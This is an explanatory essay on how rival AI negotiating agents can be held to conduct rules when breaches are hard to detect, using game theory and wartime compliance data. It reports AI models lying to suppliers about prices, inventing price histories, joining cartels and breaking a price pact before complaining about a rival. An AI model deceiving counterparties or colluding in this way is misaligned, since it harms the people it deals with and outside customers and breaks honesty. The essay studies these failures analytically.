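# Enforcing conduct rules between rival AI agents when breaches are hard to detect

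## What a conduct rule is and why a breach can stay hidden

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. These agents increasingly deal with agents that work for somebody else. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that when a firm lets an agent negotiate with its suppliers, the agent's offers and acceptances directly settle the contract terms. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees a budget of $100 each and had AI agents bargain for them over real goods. In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine a grimmer case in which two states field cyber agents, one to attack and one to defend, and each agent learns that aggression gets results fastest.

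An agent's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. Much work on AI safety tries to make an agent faithful to its principal, but this doesn't resolve conflicts between principals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even agents aligned with their own principals can conflict if the principals' interests diverge. For example, a purchasing agent may lie to a supplier out of loyalty to its principal.

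A conduct rule limits how an agent may pursue its aims against a rival, but not what those aims are. For example, "get the lowest price" is an aim, and "do not lie about other offers" is a conduct rule. A breach is an act that violates the rule, whether or not anyone notices.

The running example is a manufacturer that buys parts from a supplier, with the two firms' agents renegotiating the price every month. The firms have agreed that neither agent may invent a rival offer, so the manufacturer's agent may not make up a cheaper quote from another supplier, and the supplier's agent may not make up a keener buyer. The agreement binds the firms, but their agents negotiate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the resulting weakness the "specification-execution gap": a principal may have promised fair dealing in good faith, but the promise holds only if the agent interprets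 it as the principal intended during a negotiation.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three current language models each had to make as much money as possible from a simulated vending-machine business over a simulated year. All three lied to suppliers about the prices they were getting elsewhere.

### Why the conflict must not be zero-sum

Suppose each month's negotiation is worth the following to the two firms, in arbitrary units, with the manufacturer's payoff first.

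| | Supplier's agent complies | Supplier's agent invents offers |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's agent complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Manufacturer's agent invents offers | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Looking at a single month, each agent does better by lying whatever the other does: 5 beats 3 against an honest counterpart, and 1 beats 0 against a dishonest one. If both follow that reasoning they get 1 each. If both keep the rule they get 3 each. So both firms have a reason to want the rule, and both have a reason to break it if they can do so alone. (Playing month after month can change the calculation, because a lie today may cost honest dealing later.)

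A conduct rule can benefit both firms in a price negotiation, even though every dollar off the price is a dollar the supplier loses. Both firms have a stake in whether they close a deal, how long it takes, and how much each spends on checking the other's claims. A supplier that believes a false quote may walk away from a sale that would have suited both sides, and one that has learned to disbelieve quotes will ignore the true ones too. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. It trained a buyer and a seller together by reinforcement learning, with bargaining gain as the reward. The pair arrived at an aggressive style that favoured the seller and left the two with less in total than untrained agents got.

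In a strictly zero-sum contest, no such saving exists. The two payoffs add up to the same constant in every outcome, and so do their averages when outcomes are uncertain, so any gain a rule brings one side is a loss to the other. The side that loses has no reason to agree to the rule, or to follow it when nobody is looking. Few real conflicts are strictly zero-sum, and even enemies at war usually share an interest in limiting some of the damage. But the closer a contest comes to zero-sum, the less both parties can gain from a conduct rule, however well it is monitored.

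A rule that serves both rivals may be bad for everyone else. A price cartel has the same payoff structure as the honest-quotes rule, but the extra units come from customers. Hammond and colleagues call this collusion, meaning cooperation where outsiders want competition. Anything that helps rivals enforce a good rule on each other could also help them enforce a cartel.

### Five ways a breach escapes notice

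Two numbers describe how well anyone can spot a breach. The detection probability, q, is the chance that a breach raises an alarm. The false alarm rate, f, is the chance that an alarm goes off without a breach. Suppose a service reviews the negotiation logs and flags 40 of every 100 negotiations that contain an invented offer, along with 5 of every 100 honest ones. Then q is 0.4 and f is 0.05. If one negotiation in ten is dishonest, 1,000 negotiations produce 40 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so more than half the alarms are false. Even a correct alarm leaves the problem of attribution, which means establishing which agent, and which principal behind it, committed the breach.

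Breaches stay hidden for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the simplest case, only the violator can see the breach. In one of Andon Labs' runs, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for a discount, which the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, the model told a competing supplier by email that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. The email would have looked the same if the claim had been true. Sellers can also lie about their private costs. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 seller made a false claim about its cost to a GPT-5.1 buyer. The true cost was 22.4, below all three of the buyer's offers.

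Sometimes the other side can see everything an agent did and still not know whether it broke a rule. Andon Labs treats asking for a low price as normal negotiation and inventing a price history as lying, but a good deal of ordinary sales talk falls between the two. For example, Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to "match $2.45", which suggests a competing quote without asserting one. (Two steps later, the model falsely told a different supplier that its other wholesaler charged $2.45.) More surveillance would not settle whether the first message was a breach, because the doubt is about what the rule prohibits.

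A breach can also look like a mistake. Andon Labs notes that language models often misremember prices, so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time of writing, or if the model's reasoning shows deliberate invention. A supplier can see neither the context window nor the reasoning. Patterns in the errors can help a little. Opus 5.5 once sent a new supplier a long list of prices that its previous distributor had supposedly charged, and every price was the real one multiplied by 0.78 to 0.80. Memory errors would not lower every price by about the same fraction. But a supplier would need the real prices to notice this, and a single wrong figure has no pattern.

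Other breaches have a visible victim but no identifiable culprit. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a July 2026 test by Andon Labs in which competing models emailed each other under human pseudonyms. Each model knew that the others were AI models but not which model was using which name. A cheated agent could therefore identify the pseudonym that had cheated it, but not the model using it. In our example, the manufacturer might learn that somebody has been sending forged quotes to its suppliers but be unable to tell who, because all four of its competitors would profit from it.

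Finally, the discovery may come too late to matter. The extreme case is what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls "last-mile betrayal," in which an agent builds trust over many rounds and then defects when the stakes are highest. The victim may find out within the hour, but if no more rounds were coming, it has no cooperation left to withdraw, and the remedy has to come from a court or from security the violator posted beforehand.

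### What can hold a rule up

A rule may hold because the forbidden act is impossible. For example, the two firms could route all rival quotes through a channel that accepts only offers signed by the rival, which would block invented quotes. According to the SIPRI essay, AI laboratories already use a looser version, in which a second model evaluates an agent's intended action before the agent carries it out. Where this kind of prevention works, nobody needs to catch or punish anyone. But it is difficult to block every way of breaking a rule. An agent that can also write free text can still hint at a cheaper supplier.

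A rule may also hold because breaking it does not pay. That takes some chance of detection and some cost that follows.

An agent may also be disposed to keep the rule whether or not it would gain by breaking it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tries to describe such a disposition, in a model that helps the people it works for while avoiding deceptive actions. Disposition is the only support that works in full when a breach is possible and nobody can see it. The evidence that current models have it is uneven. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its multi-player Vending-Bench games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, and never took part, but it also invented the soda price. An agent that reliably keeps one rule can therefore be unreliable on another, and a good record on cartels is weak evidence that its quotes are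 honest.

Knowing a rule gives even less assurance that an agent will follow it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, but later moved towards similar coordination. Training may also weaken a disposition. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, reinforcement learning for bargaining gain made agents better at bargaining but less honest across several training configurations.

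If a rule relies on penalties to deter breaches, someone has to impose them. The rival can do so by retaliating or refusing further business. It can act on its own judgment that a breach occurred, but it can take away only what it controls. A third party, such as a court or marketplace operator, can levy a larger fine or exclude the violator altogether. But it has to be willing to act, and it needs evidence strong enough to convince someone who wasn't involved.

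In the July test, the rule was a price floor. That made it a cartel, but the mechanics carry over to other conduct rules. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, reasoning that the move was competitive and not fraudulent, and matched the $2.14 price. Sol, though it had broken the pact first, then complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified. Management answered every complaint by saying that it might or might not act on the report. Сизов notes that it never intervened, so the only sanction any agent faced was a competitor's price cut.

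### How likely a penalty has to be

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Becker (1974) set out the standard account of this kind of deterrence. He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere, rather than relying on special theories of the criminal mind.

Apply that to the manufacturer's agent. Let g be the extra gain from a breach, F the penalty, and p the chance that a breach ends in the penalty. Suppose the violator keeps the gain only if it escapes. The breach is then worth (1 − p)g − pF on average, compared with zero extra for complying. Compliance is at least as good when

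p ≥ g / (g + F).

An invented quote raises the payoff against an honest supplier from 3 to 5, so g = 2. With a penalty of 8, the threshold is 2/10, or 0.2, so one breach in five has to end in the penalty.

The threshold depends on whether the offender keeps the gain after conviction. In Becker's own formula, the offender keeps it and is punished as well. For an agent that cares only about average payoff, the condition becomes p ≥ g/F, which is 0.25 here. This version fits better if the manufacturer signs a cheap contract that still stands after the lie comes out in the spring.

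The probability p is smaller than q. If half of all breaches raise an alarm, half of those alarms lead to the right firm, and half of those firms pay, then p is 0.125, and the rule fails even though monitoring catches half of all breaches.

When p is low, raising F can restore deterrence, but only up to what the offender can pay. Becker showed why this appears to save money, because detection is expensive and a rarer but proportionately heavier punishment deters a risk-neutral offender just as well. In our example, a p of 0.01 would require a penalty of 198, while an honest month's profit is 3. Few firms could pay that, and raising a fine beyond the point of bankruptcy takes nothing more from the firm. How well a heavier penalty makes up for rarer detection also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Becker cited studies of seven American felonies in which the probability of conviction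 usually had more effect than the severity of punishment, and inferred that offenders like risk. We do not know whether AI agents treat risk the same way.

The basic condition leaves out false alarms. If an honest agent also pays F with probability f, honesty becomes less attractive. Assuming every alarm leads to a penalty, the threshold rises to (g + fF)/(g + F), which is 0.24 when f is 0.05. The condition also treats p as fixed, but in practice an inspector chooses how often to look and a violator responds. Inspection games model this interaction. Finally, g measures only the violator's gain. In the example, the honest supplier loses 3 when the manufacturer's agent gains 2, so a penalty large enough to deter a breach may be too small to compensate the supplier.

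The harder problem is that the manufacturer pays the fine, but its agent writes the emails. The penalty works only if the agent gives weight to the firm's loss, or if the firm responds by retraining or replacing the agent. Some agents appear not to weigh such consequences. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents competing in bids deceived by default, at rates above 0.84. When the researchers explicitly permitted deception, GPT-5's bids became more deceptive (the density measure rose from 0.64 to 0.78) but won no more often, so the gain g from the extra deception was about zero. An agent that deceives even when it gains nothing may not respond to a larger fine F either.

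## Reciprocity when breaches are seen imperfectly

Without a court or a marketplace operator, the manufacturer and the supplier can still enforce the honest-quotes rule on each other. Each deals honestly as long as the other does, and answers lies with lies in later months. This threat deters a lie only if the firms care enough about those later months. Economists measure that concern with the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next month's profit relative to this month's. δ is lower when a firm is impatient or doubts that the two will still be dealing with each other next month. If the firms have a 5% chance of parting ways each month, δ is at most 0.95, however patient they are.

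Game theorists call a game with the payoffs in the earlier table a prisoner's dilemma. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the most common in research on the repeated version, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*.

### Retaliation that never ends

A trigger strategy is a plan to comply until a breach is discovered and then retaliate. In the harshest version, the grim trigger, the retaliation never stops. The threat is credible because once each firm expects the other to lie every month, a firm that is honest alone would earn 0 instead of 1.

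Suppose both firms see every breach. An honest firm earns 3 every month, while a liar earns 5 this month and 1 in every later month. A steady payoff of x a month is worth x/(1 − δ) in total, so honesty is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A firm that values next month at least half as much as this one will keep the rule.

Now suppose a breach raises an alarm only with probability q, and that both firms hear the alarm. The lie still brings an extra 2 this month. It costs 2 a month from next month onwards, but only if the alarm goes off, so the expected cost is 2qδ/(1 − δ). The cost covers the gain when

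δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

With q = 0.2 the threshold is 0.83. (A liar that escapes faces the same choice again next month, so it is enough to check a single lie.)

False alarms make the rule harder to sustain. Let K be the extra value of a relationship that is still honest, compared with lying forever. It yields 2 extra this month and survives into the next with probability 1 − f, so K = 2 + δ(1 − f)K, which gives K = 2/(1 − δ(1 − f)). A lie raises the chance of losing K next month from f to q. Honesty is at least as good when 2 ≤ δ(q − f)K, or

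δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f).

Since δ is below 1, no amount of patience will deter lying unless q exceeds 2f. False alarms raise this threshold in two ways. They get honest firms punished too, so only the difference q − f deters lying. They also shorten the relationship, so a liar has less to lose. The factor of 2 depends on the payoffs. If a lie gains g and each month of retaliation reduces a firm's payoff by L, the condition is q > f(1 + g/L), and here g and L are both 2.

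With q = 0.2, f = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, the rule holds because δ is above the threshold of 0.91. But a false alarm arrives after 20 months on average and ends honest dealing permanently. The firms' average payoff, weighting later months by δ, falls from 3 to about 2.03. More patience lowers it further, to 1.34 at δ = 0.99, because a patient firm gives more weight to the months after the breakdown.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

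Firms can do better by retaliating for a while and then starting again. The classic model is in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter 1982, published in *Econometrica* in 1984). The members of a cartel agree to restrict output, but they see only the market price, not each other's sales. The price drops when a member secretly sells more, but also when demand is weak. Each member keeps to its quota until the price falls below a set level. Then they all compete as if there were no cartel for a fixed number of periods before returning to their quotas.

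Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, and every member knows this, so each can work out that a low price must have come from weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices. An outsider therefore can't conclude from a price war alone that somebody broke the agreement or that the agreement failed.

With the same numbers as before, the shortest punishment that deters a lie between the manufacturer and the supplier is 15 months. Their average payoff rises from 2.03 to 2.32, but they still go through about 20 honest months for every 15 months of lies, and every punishment follows a false alarm.

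There is a limit to what this kind of scheme can achieve. Let D be what an alarm costs each firm, in present value. A lie raises the chance of an alarm by q − f, so deterrence requires (q − f)D ≥ 2. Honest firms pay D with probability f every month. With D as small as deterrence allows, their average payoff is

3 − 2f/(q − f),

which is 2.33 in the example. The discount factor has dropped out of the formula. A patient firm can make do with shorter punishments relative to its horizon, but it can't reduce the loss below 2f/(q − f), which depends only on the ratio of q to f.

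That ratio matters more than q itself. If the firms switch to a stricter alarm that catches only 10% of lies but goes off in only 1% of honest months, they need 21 months of retaliation after each alarm, but their average rises to 2.78. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes a 1992 survey in which Pearce made a similar point about cartels. A cartel that punishes more kinds of price signal, but less severely, usually loses efficiency because the wider set of signals is worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

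*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) provided a general method for finding which payoffs an equilibrium can reach. It calls a set of payoffs self-generating if the players can reach each one by acting in some way today and then moving, depending on the signal, to a payoff in the same set, and if nobody would want to act differently today. Every payoff in a self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff. The method therefore replaces an endless game with a series of one-period problems.

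Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti also found that the future payoffs can all lie at the extremes of the set, which they called the "bang-bang" property. In a symmetric cartel, this means that after each signal the members either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one. Under certain conditions, efficient equilibria must have this form. They also proved that the set of average equilibrium payoffs does not shrink as players become more patient. The grim trigger's poor results at δ = 0.99 therefore come from the strategy itself, since patient players have better ones available.

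### What the signals must reveal

So far an alarm has hurt both firms, because neither knew who had lied. If the alarm also points to a suspect, the suspect can compensate the other firm, and no value is lost.

Suppose that in an honest month the alarm flags each firm with probability 0.025. If one firm lies, the alarm flags the liar with probability 0.15 and the innocent firm with probability 0.05. The total chance of an alarm is therefore the same as before, with q = 0.2 when one firm lies and f = 0.05 when both are honest. The flagged firm must give the other a price concession worth X next month. A liar is 0.1 more likely to pay X than to receive it, so at δ = 0.95 a concession of about 21, or seven months of honest profit, cancels the gain of 2 from lying. The flagged firm pays because refusing would end the relationship, which is worth 40 more than permanent lying. Honest firms still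 face false alarms, but they receive concessions as often as they make them, so each averages a profit of 3 a month. This holds even though the alarm is no more sensitive than before and, when one firm lies, a quarter of alarms flag the wrong firm.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved the general result, one of game theory's folk theorems, in 1994. If the public signals are informative enough, sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any combination of payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than it could secure for itself if the others were hostile.

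*Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005) explains two requirements on the signals, individual and pairwise full rank. Individual full rank means that each player's possible actions lead to statistically different signals, so lying changes the odds of what everyone sees. Pairwise full rank means that a deviation by one player also looks statistically different from a deviation by another. Neither requires certainty. An alarm that sounds equally often whichever firm lies can satisfy individual full rank but not pairwise full rank, which is why the firms in the previous section had to punish each other together. Attribution, even if it is often wrong, makes punishment much less harmful to honest parties.

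The theorem extends to larger groups. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies it to firms that have promised to share security information with each other. Each firm would rather receive information than disclose it, and none can be sure the others have disclosed everything. If a central monitor publishes an imperfect assessment to all of them, they can base their cooperation on it, although punishment phases may still occur.

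Larger groups can also make the signals too weak. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) considers signals that barely change when any one player changes its action, as often happens when a signal aggregates the behaviour of many players. It formalizes this condition using differential privacy, a concept from data protection. Under this condition, play in every equilibrium of the repeated game is close to a one-shot equilibrium in every period. For example, if a marketplace published only the monthly number of disputed quotes among a thousand suppliers, one more lie would hardly change the number, so q would be close to f and each supplier would have almost no reason to be honest.

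Even with good signals, a folk theorem shows only that cooperation is one possible equilibrium. Permanent lying is another, and there are many in between. Two agents from different developers could each follow a sensible plan and still fail to cooperate if one expects a 15-month punishment and the other expects a concession.

### Tit-for-tat and the cost of mistakes

Tit-for-tat is a much simpler way to reciprocate. A player complies in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. But the players in those tournaments saw each other's moves correctly.

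Suppose two firms both play tit-for-tat, and the manufacturer's agent misquotes a price by accident. The supplier answers with a lie next month, just as the manufacturer's agent returns to honesty. The manufacturer then answers that lie, and the two take turns. A second mistake can restore honesty or turn the alternation into mutual lying, with equal probability. Mutual lying lasts until another mistake brings back the alternation. In the long run the firms spend a quarter of their time both honest, a quarter both lying, and half taking turns. Their average payoff is

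(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

Rarer mistakes don't change this figure, although the firms take longer to reach it. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that even arbitrarily low levels of noise sharply worsen tit-for-tat's performance, and that some unconditional generosity can repair it without inviting exploitation. In experiments with people, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that noise reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and that generosity helped to overcome the problem. In the simulations in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013), populations with noise could settle on the grim trigger, but that outcome was uncooperative. The cooperative outcome was a mix of strategies,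 the most common of which was called Forgiver.

A firm can forgive only so many breaches before its rival starts to exploit it. Suppose it sees every breach and lets each one pass with probability m. A liar gains 2 this month. Next month the other firm retaliates with probability 1 − m, and if it does, a liar that has gone back to honesty gets 0 instead of 3. For δ near 1, an occasional lie brings no net gain if 3(1 − m) ≥ 2, so m can be at most 1/3. The occasional liar sets the limit because a firm that lied every month would be easier to deter. It would average 5 − 4(1 − m), which stays at or below 3 as long as m is no more than 1/2.

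This level of generosity is associated with Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 work. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) describes their simulation, which began with 99 random strategies that respond only to the rival's last move and one that was almost tit-for-tat. More successful strategies then spread. The near-copy of tit-for-tat grew for a while, but a generous version eventually replaced all the others. *Frozen Evolution* puts the generous version's rate of forgiveness at about 30%.

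Forgiveness can recover most of the payoff lost to mistakes. Suppose each firm misreads the other 5% of the time in both directions, so that q is 0.95 and f is 0.05. Strict tit-for-tat gives an average payoff of 2.25. If both firms ignore a quarter of alarms, the average rises to 2.87, and neither firm gains by lying deliberately, as before. Language models may be open to the same adjustment. *Playing repeated games with large language models* reports that GPT-4 went back to cooperating when its prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

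Hidden breaches leave less room for this. If a firm notices a breach only with probability q, the liar faces retaliation with probability q(1 − m). Deterrence now requires 3q(1 − m) ≥ 2, so

m ≤ 1 − 2/(3q).

A firm that sees 90% of breaches can forgive up to 26% of those it sees and still deter lying. At 80% it can forgive 17%, and at 70% only 5%. Below q = 2/3, even a firm that retaliates against every breach it sees cannot deter a lie. This calculation ignores false alarms, which slightly lower the share a firm can forgive.

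When a firm misses a breach, it doesn't retaliate, just as if it had forgiven the other firm. Suppose a log-review service, like the one in the previous section with q = 0.4 and f = 0.05, gives each firm separate reports on the other. Two firms that play strict tit-for-tat on those reports average a payoff of about 2.92, because most of the retaliation also goes unnoticed and the cycle soon ends. Despite this high average, a firm that began to lie on purpose would escape retaliation 60% of the time and come out ahead. A long record of peaceful dealing between two such agents is therefore weak evidence that the rule would hold if one of them started looking for an advantage.

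Longer punishments can make up for weak detection. Tit-for-tat reduces the liar's payoff by at most 3 for each breach the rival sees. A grim trigger can reduce a patient liar's payoff far more, and without false alarms it works for any q above zero. With false alarms, the longer punishment also falls on honest firms. An agent's designers therefore have to weigh deterring liars against punishing honest firms, and they can't do so sensibly without estimating both q and f.

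### When each side has its own evidence

In the models with trigger strategies, monitoring is public, meaning that both firms see the same signal. Rivals are often in a worse position because each sees only its own signals and does not know what the other has seen. In 1964, the economist George Stigler described such a case, in which firms secretly cut prices for some customers and each rival has only its own sales figures to go on. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) explains that the mathematics is hard here because the players share no common information.

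The threat of retaliation can fail even when the private signals are fairly good. Suppose both firms plan to use a grim trigger, and each has its own alarm, with errors independent of the other's. After the first month, the manufacturer's alarm goes off. If the threat works, the supplier had no reason to lie, so the manufacturer should conclude that the alarm is false. With f = 0.05, there is also a 95% chance that the supplier's alarm stayed silent and that the supplier intends to be honest next month. The manufacturer would gain 2 now by retaliating, but would risk setting off the supplier's alarm and ending the relationship. If that risk was enough to keep it honest in the first month, it is normally enough now, so the manufacturer ignores its alarm. The supplier can predict this, so the threat no longer keeps it honest.

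A public alarm avoids the problem, even if it is equally unreliable. Both firms hear it and each expects the other to retaliate, so a firm that stayed honest would get 0 instead of 1. This holds even though both know the alarm was false.

According to *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017), Matsushima (1991) showed that permanent defection is the only equilibrium without randomisation if two conditions hold. The two players' signals must be independent given their actions, and neither player may condition its behaviour on information irrelevant to payoffs.

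One remedy is to make the evidence less private. Heller cites work by Mailath and Morris showing that some equilibria that exist with public signals survive if the two sides' signals are almost perfectly correlated. The rivals can also tell each other what they saw, but they have to be willing to tell the truth. A firm might stay silent about an alarm because reporting it may start a punishment that the firm also suffers. It might invent alarms if its rival would have to pay it a fine. In 1998, Compte, and Kandori and Matsushima, addressed this by constructing equilibria in which a player earns the same whether or not it reports truthfully. For example, the fine could go to a third party.

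Sugaya's *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2012) showed that, with free communication, a folk theorem holds under private monitoring if individual full rank is satisfied. Communication could therefore help sustain the honest-quotes rule, but it could also help sustain cartels. Heller mentions a result by Awaya and Krishna in which cheap talk lets firms collude more than they could without it.

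### Strategies that do not depend on guessing

Another remedy needs no communication. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 2002) proved that patient players with sufficiently accurate private monitoring can reach any feasible payoffs that give each more than it could secure alone. Each player randomises so that the other is always indifferent between complying and breaching. A player then does not need to guess what the other saw, because its best replies are the same either way. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) named these equilibria "belief-free".

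In a simple version with δ = 0.95, q = 0.9 and f = 0.05, an honest firm that hears an alarm starts lying with probability 7.0%. A lying firm returns to honesty with probability 3.5% after each month without an alarm. If the manufacturer follows this plan, the supplier gains 2 now by lying while the manufacturer is honest, but loses exactly 2 in expected retaliation. If the supplier lies while the manufacturer is retaliating, it gains 1 and loses exactly 1, because the lie delays the manufacturer's return to honesty. The supplier may as well follow the same plan, and if both start out honest, each averages 2.88.

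This version has a solution only if q exceeds (1 + 4f)/3, which is 0.4 when f is 0.05, so it would fail with the 20% detection rate of the earlier example. Ely and colleagues describe an extension by Matsushima that works in the prisoner's dilemma when signals are independent, even if they carry very little information. It adds a review phase, so the players judge each other on many rounds together. Ely and colleagues also found that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free strategies cannot produce a full folk theorem, even as the noise vanishes.

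The exact indifference also depends on the rival's discount factor, which a firm is unlikely to know to two decimal places. The probabilities of 7.0% and 3.5% are right for a discount factor of 0.95. A rival with a factor of 0.96 would strictly prefer to be honest every month, and so would have no reason to retaliate, while one with a factor below 0.95 would prefer to lie. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) examines equilibria that are robust to the discount factor, and finds that this requirement rules out more as monitoring gets worse. Worse monitoring makes randomisation more important, and randomisation is hard to enforce without knowing how patient the players are.

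Heller's own objection is that cooperation can break down in a population of players that try new strategies and copy those that do well. A player in a belief-free equilibrium is indifferent, so nothing stops it from drifting towards another strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who breach whenever a breach is among the optimal actions can take over, and players who always breach can then displace them. Heller left open whether any other mechanism could support stable cooperation with independent private signals and no communication. The result is about evolving populations, but developers who keep whichever negotiating agent earns the most would create similar pressure.

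People do not seem to play this way either. A 2013 experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, which Heller cites, found that people retaliate more severely when monitoring is more accurate. In the belief-free calculation, retaliation should be milder when monitoring is more accurate, because a liar is more likely to face it.

### Conflicts that break the assumptions

All these results assume that the two sides will keep meeting, that each can hurt the other, and that retaliation affects only the two of them. In many conflicts, at least one of these assumptions is false.

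If both firms know which month is their last, neither has anything to lose by lying in it. Honesty in the month before then earns no later reward, so they lie in that month too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An uncertain end is less damaging, because it only lowers δ. In the example with q = 0.2 and f = 0.05, δ must be at least 0.91, so even perfectly patient firms need to expect about 11 months of dealings, counting the present one. An alarm that arrives long after the breach weakens the threat in a similar way, because the penalty comes later.

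A breach may also remove the rival that would have retaliated. A false quote could push a supplier into bankruptcy, or a forbidden cyberattack could disable the other state's defensive agent. Suppose both sides see every breach, but each breach has a chance k of eliminating the victim, after which the survivor earns 5 a month. The threshold for the grim trigger rises from 1/2 to

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − k)).

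With k = 0.25, the minimum δ is 0.67. Once k reaches 0.5, no δ below 1 is high enough. More patience no longer helps at that point, because a more patient violator also puts more value on the years it will have without a rival.

When power is unequal, the party with the most freedom to harm others can be the hardest to hold to a rule by reciprocity. Suppose the supplier is so large that a month of mutual lying leaves it with 2.5 instead of 1. Retaliation then lowers its payoff by 0.5 a month, so by the formula q > f(1 + g/L), the detection probability q must exceed five times the false alarm rate f. Values of 0.2 for q and 0.05 for f no longer meet this condition, though they would still deter the smaller manufacturer.

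Answering a breach in kind may hurt the wrong people. Suppose the rule is "do not attack third parties" and a rival's agent attacks a hospital network. If the rival doesn't care about the patients of another hospital, L is close to zero and threatening to attack that hospital deters nothing. If it does care, the threat may work, but with imperfect monitoring the punishment phases occur even when nobody has cheated, and outsiders suffer in each of them. Wartime reprisals raise the same problem. The injured side can avoid it by choosing a sanction that falls on the violator, such as cutting off trade or keeping a deposit, but it still has to know who the violator was.

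## What the laws of war show about reciprocity

States at war also have to enforce rules on each other without a court that can stop a breach during the fighting. The political scientist James Morrow has compiled the best statistical record of how often they succeed. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), he described the record as mixed and argued that states enforce treaties on the laws of war through reciprocity. He developed the argument in a book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014). The detailed figures come from a draft of the book in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a collection of New York University seminar papers, and may differ from those in the published book.

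### How often enemies kept the rules

The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case records how one state treated one enemy on one issue, such as how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. The nine issues are aerial bombing, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, declarations of war, and the wounded.

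Morrow and Hyeran Jo used the treaties to define major and minor violations. They then searched histories and news reports, and scored how serious each side's violations were and how often it committed them. They combined the two scores into four levels of compliance. "Full" means no reported violations, and "high" means only minor violations or infrequent major ones. "Low" means major violations were common, and "noncompliance" means they were so widespread that the rule no longer mattered. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% noncompliance. These figures probably overstate compliance, because some atrocities left no record.

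Enemies tended to comply with the laws of war to a similar degree. The two sides reached the same level of compliance in 54% of cases and came within one level of each other in 93%. Even if their records had been unrelated, 33% would have matched exactly and 78% would have come within one level. Some of the remaining resemblance arises because certain rules are easier for everyone to keep. The two sides' compliance was still linked when Morrow controlled for the issue, the type of government and the balance of power. But each score covers a whole war, so it can't show which side was responding to the other. The data also can't show how often the threat of retaliation worked, since two sides that both kept a rule may have had no wish to break it.

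Full compliance was barely more common when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, or formally accepted it as binding (42%), than in other cases (39%). But when both had ratified, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely. Reciprocal responses were 28% to 162% stronger, with other factors held constant. A stronger response deters some breaches, but it also means that each breach worsens the other side's conduct more, which may be why the averages hardly differ. Conduct was worst when only one of the two had ratified.

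Morrow treats ratification as a signal of intent. Democracies that had ratified a treaty behaved better than democracies that had not, while ratification alone made little difference for other governments. But ratification loses its value as a signal if every country does it. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, Chilton notes that 196 countries have signed the 1949 Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting prisoners, civilians and the wounded. An enemy can now learn little from membership about how any of them will fight.

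### How soon the first breach comes

Morrow's model predicts early breaches, because a state that stands to gain from breaking a rule loses part of the gain by waiting. The data fit this prediction. A side had about a 15% chance of breaking a given rule within the first month of a war, and over 40% within a year. The daily risk fell by more than half in the first month and to an eighth of its starting level after a year. States that had kept a rule for a year may have been more law-abiding from the start, so the decline doesn't show that states became more trustworthy as a war went on.

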